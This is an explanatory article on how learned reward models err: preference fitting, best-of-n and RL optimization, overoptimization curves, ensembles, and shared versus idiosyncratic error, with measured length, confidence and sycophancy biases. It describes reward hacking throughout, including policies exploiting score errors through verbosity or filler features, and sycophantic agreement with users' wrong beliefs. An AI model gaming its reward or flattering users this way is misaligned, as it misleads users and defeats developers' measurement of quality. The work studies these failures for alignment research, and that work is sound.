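# Structured versus idiosyncratic error in learned reward functions

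## How a reward model is learned and how its errors are exploited

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should measure how good the response is (the target quality). Developers of language models need such a score because no formula captures the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or a sensible tone, and people cannot grade every response produced in training. The best-known method that uses reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score highly.

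A reward model's score never exactly matches the quality it is meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this difference the proxy gap and find one whether the judgments come from people, another AI model or an automatic checker. The remedy depends on whether the error is an accident of one training run or has a cause that affects every model trained in a similar way.

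### Learning scores from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person (or an AI judge) preferred. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and that the strengths set the odds of each choice:

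$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The network often starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with one added layer that outputs a single number.

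The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective.

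The missing constant does no harm in a single reward model, but it can when several are combined. Suppose two models rank the answers to a prompt identically, but all of the second model's scores are 5 lower. Taking the lower of the two scores for each answer, as a precaution, then always selects the second model's score, and the gap of 5 looks like strong disagreement where there is none. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. A plain average of the models doesn't need this fix, at least for ranking answers to the same prompt, because the constants shift all the averages equally.

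### Two ways to use the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) repeatedly samples responses and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate, so developers add a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

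$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

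The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies every response's weight and $Z(x)$ by the same factor.

The exponential makes errors dangerous. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% under the reference policy. The rare answer is the worst but has the highest score, because the reward model gives credit for a feature unrelated to quality. On ordinary samples this reward model looks useful, since it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. If the rare answer scores 0.3 above both of the others,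 its probability under the optimal policy rises from 2% to 29% when $\beta$ is 0.1, and to 89% when $\beta$ is 0.05.

Best-of-n also moves the output away from the reference policy, though slowly. The KL divergence it produces is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

### How the wrong answer wins

Take four candidate answers, with errors that average exactly zero:

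| Answer | Target quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | +1.6 | 2.1 |

If the policy writes only A, the user gets a response of quality 1.0. If it also writes B, selection picks B, and the quality rises to 2.0. Adding C changes nothing. When D is added, its score is too high, at 2.1, and beats B's 1.5, so selection picks D and the quality falls to 0.5, the lowest of the four.

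*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a real example of a reward model scoring a wrong answer highly. In a school arithmetic problem about three people's laundry, one response used numbered steps and equations but took half of the wrong person's amount and got 50 pounds instead of 100. It scored in the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. A short, correct answer to another problem ranked 976th out of 1,000.

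Picking the highest-scoring answer is likely to select one whose score is too high. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n, where each further candidate is another chance to draw an answer with a badly inflated score. For errors that are independent noise, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the winner's expected overstatement as the product of the noise's share of the variance in scores, the standard deviation of the scores, and the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the expected overstatement is about 0.7 for four candidates and 1.8 for a hundred.

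In that example, the true quality of the winner rises by the same 0.7 and 1.8. Noise of this kind wastes half the effort of selection, but additional selection still does no harm on average. Some numerical errors do not matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same constant still ranks every answer correctly. Quality falls as the score rises only if the error is largest in the answers that optimization favours.

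### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns higher scores by exploiting the reward model's errors in ways that reduce target quality. Overoptimization is pushing the policy so far towards a high score that target quality levels off or falls. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a policy against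 each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, while tracking the gold score.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and came down. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. For reinforcement learning the second term contains $\log d$ in place of $d$. Bigger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty, in their setup, worked like stopping early: it limited how far the policy went without buying a better gold score at any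 given distance, though they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

They also asked what kind of error could make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score could not explain the decline, because a higher proxy score would still predict a higher gold score, though with a smaller gain. Their main candidate was the reward model's behaviour outside its training data. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after further length has stopped helping. They had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. An error like this depends on a feature of the response, so any policy that can produce the feature can get the reward for it.

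The experiment could not detect errors that the gold model and its proxies shared, because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer to real settings. The experiment also could not detect mistakes in the human judgments behind the gold model.

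Later work has repeated the design at larger scale and, more usefully, replaced the gold model with better measurements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the best gold score a proxy can deliver grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, that square root rises by only 40%. In their theory, the useful KL budget is about the logarithm of the amount of data, and optimizing beyond it brings no further gain.

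Yu and colleagues used problems with known answers, so they needed no gold model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n with an open reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. This is the cleanest confirmation of the decline because the known answers don't share the reward model's errors.

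The same curve appears when the score comes from an AI judge using a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions and had a second, stronger judge grade its answers on a separate benchmark during training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

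Target quality does not always decline. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain mathematical conditions, it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to the program that scored candidate movements in simulated robot tasks. In one task, the safe completion rate fell from 50% to 10% as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75. The flawed scores still helped on average. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect scorer.

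### Asking several models

An obvious precaution against the errors of a single reward model is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response and whose scores are then combined, most simply by taking the mean. The easiest way to get different members is to repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator. The seed determines such things as the initial values of untrained weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with different seeds and identical data produce somewhat different networks, which make somewhat different errors.

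Averaging several reward models reduces error for the same reason that repeating a measurement does. If five models have independent errors of equal size, the typical error of their mean is $1/\sqrt{5}$ of a single model's, or about 45%. If two more reward models score the four answers above, with errors of −0.5 and −0.2 on D, averaging all three models reduces the error on D from 1.6 to 0.3 and its score to 0.8. If their errors on B are +0.2 and +0.3, B's average score is exactly 2.0, and B correctly wins provided A and C stay near their true values. An answer that one model overrates is now less likely to win unless the others overrate it too. Several methods also lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as pessimism.

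An ensemble helps only if its models make different errors. Suppose all three models overrate D by 1.6, giving it an average score of 2.1. D then beats B again, even though the errors on B cancel completely, and adding more models with the same flaw would not help. The three scores for D are also identical, so a check for disagreement would not detect the error. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which every reward model in the ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user. Models trained on the same preference pairs, often from the same starting network, can easily learn the same errors.

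## Shared, idiosyncratic and structured error defined

A reward model's error on a response is its score minus the response's target quality. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, call this difference the preference residual. The subtraction needs a common scale because preference data don't fix the level of the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore convert every model's scores to one scale and exclude each model's offset for the prompt, the constant amount by which it scores all responses to that prompt too high or too low. The remaining error varies between responses and can change which response scores highest.

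### Error relative to the labels and relative to the target

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some preference pairs from training and counting how often the model picks the response that the rater picked. This measures error relative to the labels, which differs from error relative to the target whenever the raters reward the wrong thing.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and one response agrees with it while another corrects it. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A reward model that learns this lead reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. It matches 60% of the held-out labels for this pair, the most any model could match. But if the target is truthfulness, it ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

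More data of the same kind will not remove a bias in the raters' choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealized reward model with unlimited data and capacity. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing response winning are positive. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats, so raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without agreeing responses scoring higher on average. Suppose a correcting response is compared with ten agreeing ones, of which nine beat it 60% of the time and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the agreeing responses score about 0.09 lower on average. Nine of them still outscore the correction,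 however, so best-of-n selection among all eleven responses would pick one of those nine.

Comparing raters with each other does not guard against shared bias either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* points out that raters who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction, and quality checks based on their agreement would not remove that bias.

The right standard for measuring error depends on the purpose. The labels are the right standard for predicting what raters will choose. Reward hacking means a loss of target quality, so error there has to be measured against the target, even though nobody can observe the target directly and somebody has to define it. Some disputes about whether a reward model is biased are disputes about the target. A developer who counts warmth as part of helpfulness will find less error in a high score for a flattering reply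 than one who counts only accuracy.

### The common part and the individual part

Take an ensemble of $J$ reward models and write the error of model $j$ on a response as

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

The common part $c$ is the shared error, and the part $u_j$ specific to model $j$ is that model's idiosyncratic error. In the simplest case, these parts are independent, each averages zero over the candidate responses, and every $u_j$ has the same variance. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one model's error and $\rho$ the fraction of it that comes from $c$. Then $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two models' errors, because $c$ is the only part they share.

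Averaging the scores leaves $c$ untouched and divides the variance of the individual parts by $J$. The variance of the mean's error $\bar e$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

However many models join the ensemble, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. Another way to express this is to ask how many fully independent models would give an equally accurate mean. Setting the variance equal to $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$ gives the effective number of models:

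$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

For positive $\rho$, this number stays below $1/\rho$ when there is more than one model. If half of the error variance is shared, a thousand models count as slightly fewer than two independent ones.

Disagreement on a response is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. When the mean is subtracted from each score, the target quality and $c$ both cancel, which leaves only the individual parts. The expected disagreement $D$ is

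$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

The variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement add up to exactly $\sigma^2$. For a given size of individual models' errors, one can therefore grow only if the other shrinks. With five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
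| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Anyone who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would choose the ensemble in the last row, which has the least accurate mean.

This comparison holds $\sigma^2$ fixed, but in practice errors may be larger on some responses than on others. Suppose that on unfamiliar responses the variance of the individual parts rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while the variance of the shared part $c$ stays at 0.5. The disagreement among five models then rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and the error variance of their mean rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Disagreement is higher on the riskier responses, which is what variance-based methods rely on, but 0.5 of the 0.8 comes from the shared part, which disagreement does not measure.

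A related identity holds for each response and needs no assumptions about correlation. The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1995, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses (2022)* restates it. Three models that misjudge an answer by +1.6, −0.5 and −0.2 have an average squared error of 0.95 and a disagreement of 0.86. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the mean's error of 0.3. If all three overrate the answer by 1.6, the average squared error is 2.56 and the disagreement is zero, so the mean's squared error is also 2.56. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning (2023)* extends the identity to many other measures of error. Calculating the mean's squared error from the disagreement also requires the members' average squared error, which cannot be calculated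 without the target. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot determine $c$.

Real reward models differ in the size of their errors, and some pairs have more similar errors than others. The general formula for the variance of the mean sums the covariances of all pairs of models, including each model with itself, and divides by $J^2$. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models had an effective number of about 1.5. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against a separate learned judge, and noise in that judge's scores would look like shared error.

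### Shared and structured are different properties

Whether an error is shared depends on how several models score the same response. Whether it is structured depends on how the error changes from one response to another as some feature, such as length, changes. An error can have either property without the other:

| | Follows a recurring feature | Follows no recurring feature |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | One seed rewards semicolons | One seed happens to overrate a particular answer |
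| **Every model in the ensemble** | All overrate long answers | All accept the same false date |

Suppose one of five models adds 0.5 to the score for each semicolon, while the other four score correctly. On an answer with ten semicolons, that model's score is 5 too high. The mean is 1 too high and the disagreement is 4, which is easy to notice. A policy trained against the faulty model alone could learn to fill its answers with semicolons. Averaging the five models reduces the incentive to 0.1 per semicolon, which a policy could still exploit if nothing else in the score opposed it. Structured error can therefore cause reward hacking even when only one model has it.

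An obscure fact gives the opposite case. Suppose every model has learned the same wrong date for a minor battle. All of them overrate answers that give this date, and they do so without disagreeing. For two models that accept or reject claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept a false claim:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

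Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which the models accept false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, the mistakes coincide on 1% of false claims. This overlap rises to 3.7% if the correlation is 0.3, and to 10% if the mistakes are identical.

Language models often share errors when they make rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)* compares 15 models and finds that the average errors of two models on the same questions correlate at about 0.65, using measures that extreme values do not dominate. It lists similar training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. A mistake in the answer key is an error in measuring the target, but it looks just like an error that all the models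 share.

The word "structured" is useful only for errors that follow features recurring across many prompts. Otherwise every error would be structured, since even the false date could be called a feature that the error follows perfectly. The distinction matters for optimization because a false date raises the score on a few questions about one battle, whereas a policy that learns to write at length can raise its score on almost every prompt.

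Length is a harder case, because longer answers are sometimes better. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated ratings, where the experimenter controls the size of the true effect. Three language models and three human raters score 120 written requests to a professor for more time. Length correlates at 0.38 with the human scores, partly because the extra words include supporting reasons and courtesies, and at 0.56 with the models' scores. To isolate the excess, Kishore subtracts the average human score from the average model score. The difference grows by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. If the human scores are the target, only this excess is error. The usual checks did not reveal it, since the models' average correlated at 0.88 with the human average, well above the customary threshold of 0.70.

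The excess may also begin only at a certain length, as in the case Gao and colleagues suspected. If extra detail stops helping at 300 words but the score keeps rising at the rate that was correct until then, the score has no length error up to 300 words and a growing error beyond that. Such a reward model could do well on a test set of short answers. Removing all credit for length would create the opposite error, because thorough answers under 300 words would then score too low.

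### Shared among which models?

Whether an error is shared depends on which models are being compared. Suppose five reward models trained on one dataset each overrate a long answer by 0.8, and five trained on another dataset each overrate it by 0.2. The first five agree with each other, so their whole error of 0.8 is shared. Across all ten, the average error is 0.5, and each model deviates from it by +0.3 or −0.3. Adding the second group therefore turns 0.3 of the first group's shared error into idiosyncratic error, which appears as disagreement, but the remaining 0.5 is still shared and stays undetected. The combined mean is also less accurate than the second group's mean, and one cannot tell from the scores alone which group is better.

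Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the general result for reward models drawn independently from a distribution of training runs. As the ensemble grows, a policy optimized against its mean approaches the quality of one optimized against the average reward model of that distribution. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. The policy therefore approaches the best one possible if the average reward model is correct, but if that average is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more precisely.

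*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows the effect of widening a set of answers from one model to several, using numerical estimates instead of reward scores. When one language model answered the same question repeatedly, an error common to all its answers made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. Averaging single answers from five models by different developers gave an error 25.8% lower than the average member's, and also lower than the best member's. Much of the error shared by one model's repeated answers was therefore specific to that model.

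The five models still shared a good deal of error. Across the ten models in this part of the study, the average correlation between two models' errors on the same questions was 0.63. It fell to 0.41 when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed 144 of the 529 questions because their reference answers looked implausible, so some of the apparent shared error probably came from the answer key. But they removed questions where the reference answer was far from the models' median estimate, which would also exclude questions that most of the models really did get badly wrong, so 0.41 may be too low.

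The choice of set also changes statistics meant to measure reliability. In Kishore's example, the reliability coefficient for the same design is 0.93 if the three language models represent all capable models, and 0.98 if they are the only models of interest. In the second case, a preference peculiar to one of the three no longer counts as error, because the coefficient describes the judgment of that particular panel, and the preference is part of that judgment.

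With a single model, all error is shared by definition. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short answers against checklists, and it got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. Zhu explains that data from a single judge contain no variation between judges, so no statistic from the same data can separate the judge's errors from real differences between the answers.

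### How these terms relate to bias, uncertainty and label noise

Statisticians divide error into bias and variance by imagining many repetitions of the training. Bias is the distance between the average result and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the results around their average. Shared error resembles bias and idiosyncratic error resembles variance, but the match depends on what changes between repetitions. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws (2024)* defines one variance over datasets and another over initial weights, each with its own bias. *What causes the test error? (2020)* divides the variance into parts due to label noise, the choice of training examples and the initial weights.

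The members of a seed ensemble all learn from the same dataset. Suppose the preferred responses in that dataset happen to contain more bullet points than those in a new sample would. A statistician would count the resulting preference for bullet points as variance, because it would change across datasets. In the seed ensemble it is shared error, because every member learns it. The word "bias" is also ambiguous, because researchers use it for any preference that depends on a feature, as in "length bias". If only one seed learns to prefer semicolons, that preference is a bias in this sense but part of the variance in the statistical sense.

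Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested how much of the variance a seed ensemble captures. They trained ten networks on one set of noisy points from a known curve and compared their spread with that of networks trained on 20 separately drawn datasets. The seed ensemble underestimated the full variance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty (2025)*, however, found that training randomness appears to account for most of the uncertainty it measured. If that also held for reward models, seed ensembles would capture most of the variance but still miss the bias.

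Machine-learning researchers also distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. If two responses are so close that raters split evenly, further comparisons will not make the next rater's choice predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *RewardUQ (2026)* describes reward models that give each score an upper and a lower bound to express the epistemic uncertainty left by a finite dataset.

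Shared error is usually epistemic by this definition, since better information could reduce it, but it is hard to measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking (2026)* estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of the annotators' ratings, and assumes that these uncertainties limit how wrong the reward can be. The assumption fails if all the annotators like flattery and all the models learn that preference, because both spreads can then be small while the error is large.

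An ensemble's estimate of the noise in the data can also include its own bias. In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, the networks failed to follow the curve where it was hardest to learn, although the data there contained almost no noise. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high in that region, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. *JUCAL (2026)* argues that this confusion disappears when the models are flexible enough to represent the truth. Jiménez and colleagues also hold that flexibility removes the error of an overly simple model, but they maintain that finite data and regularization still bias flexible networks. A sufficiently flexible reward model can also match the raters' choices perfectly, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty about the labels, and still be wrong about the target.

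Random label noise does less harm than a systematic bias of the same size. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short, good answer to a long, worse one. Replacing a quarter of the labels with coin flips reduces this share to 57.5%, so the better answer still ranks first. If that quarter instead always favours the longer answer, the share falls to 45% and the ranking reverses. Collecting more data leads to the right ranking in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

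Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences (2026)* reports that a model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted still chose the better response in 80.4% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A model trained on entirely random labels scored 53.2%, close to chance. Random noise can still cause shared error in a seed ensemble, because all the members train on the same mistaken labels. If a small dataset happens to contain several mistakes in favour of one kind of answer, all the members can learn to overrate it.

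## Length, style, confidence and sycophancy as errors that recur across reward models

Testing whether reward models share a real error requires giving them the same responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five publicly available models. The oldest, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, builds on a small network called DeBERTa. Three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series went through the same training procedure but started from different language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fifth, from the research institute AllenAI, also started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

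| Reward model | Picks a short correct solution over a wrong one | Picks a long correct solution over a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
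| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

### Length

Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2024) that response length correlates with the preference labels in training datasets, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues recount in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). This correlation doesn't show an error, because the longer answers may also be better.

Fein and colleagues therefore held correctness fixed. They had a language model write many solutions to problems from GSM8K, then chose one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) per problem. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was the original or the expanded version.

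Length affected the accuracy of all five reward models. DeBERTa performed at about chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but picked the correct one 83.7% of the time when it was much longer. The four newer models were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate when the correct solution was long, often scoring a short wrong solution higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The language model that wrote the long versions was also small, at 8 billion parameters, and may have added clumsy or mistaken passages, which could also explain part of the drop.

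Even the newer models do not penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, their scores rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, against 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations are calculated across different prompts and don't control for quality. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same open-ended prompt, the average correlation between length and score ranged from −0.06 for the AllenAI model to +0.17 for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B averaged +0.13 there but penalized long solutions in the mathematics test, so a single number with a fixed sign cannot describe a model's length bias.

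Length errors in opposite directions can cancel when an ensemble averages its members' scores. Suppose each extra 100 words changes one model's error by +0.3 and the errors of three others by −0.1 each. These changes average zero, so the mean score has no length error, although the members disagree more as answers get longer. Without the first model, the mean keeps the full −0.1 penalty, and the members' disagreement doesn't grow with length. An ensemble of the four newer models would likewise keep a shared length penalty on long mathematical solutions.

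Adding DeBERTa would introduce an opposing error, but DeBERTa can't distinguish right from wrong solutions of similar length. Its scores would also need rescaling to have any effect. On RewardBench 2, its scores for preferred responses averaged 0.51, while those of one of the Skywork models averaged 18.

### Hedged answers and answer position

Fein and colleagues also put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from four benchmarks that cover mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U marks an expression of uncertainty, they consider this the right order of scores for a reward model that is competent at the task:

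$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, so a preference for directness is not always an error. It becomes one when the model scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. These errors reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by at least 9 points for every model.

The reward models also tended to prefer direct answers when both answers were wrong and the hedged one should have won. The direct wrong answer won more than half the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where the hedged version won 62.6% of the time. Whether a model could rank the plain answers correctly made little difference. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer in at least 93% of cases on every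 benchmark when it could rank them correctly, and in at least 87% when it could not.

The preference is so one-sided here that the models' separate averages show that they err on mostly the same questions, which averages usually do not reveal. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one in only 0.7%, 1.8%, 3.3% and 5.6% of cases. Even if these exceptions never overlapped, all four models would score the direct wrong answer higher on more than 88% of the questions. Models in an ensemble of these four would therefore rarely differ in the direction of the error.

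Reward models also respond to stated confidence largely regardless of accuracy. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the models favoured high confidence more often on questions they got right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and near zero for DeBERTa.

The effect of answer position is less uniform. When the possible answers appeared in a list, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the four newer models were more accurate if it came first. When the options were written as running text, DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 37 points between the two positions. The size of the bias in the newer models depends heavily on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24 points on the mathematics questions but less than 2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

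### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. To isolate it, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. Agreement with the suggestion should have stayed at zero, but it ranged from 23.7% to 63.3%.

For DeBERTa, some of this may be general instability. It agreed with the user's correct suggestions only 60.2% of the time, although it had chosen the correct answer to all these questions before the user suggested anything. The AllenAI model more clearly follows the user, agreeing with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which starts from a Llama model of the same generation and size, agreed with only 30.8% of wrong suggestions, so later training can make a large difference.

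All five models tend to agree too much, but these rates don't show how often they do so on the same questions. Each rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those the model first answered correctly.

Shapira and colleagues measured sycophancy by comparing the reward scores of agreeing and correcting replies. They used prompts in which a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the error. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This happened slightly more with challenges than with suggestions.

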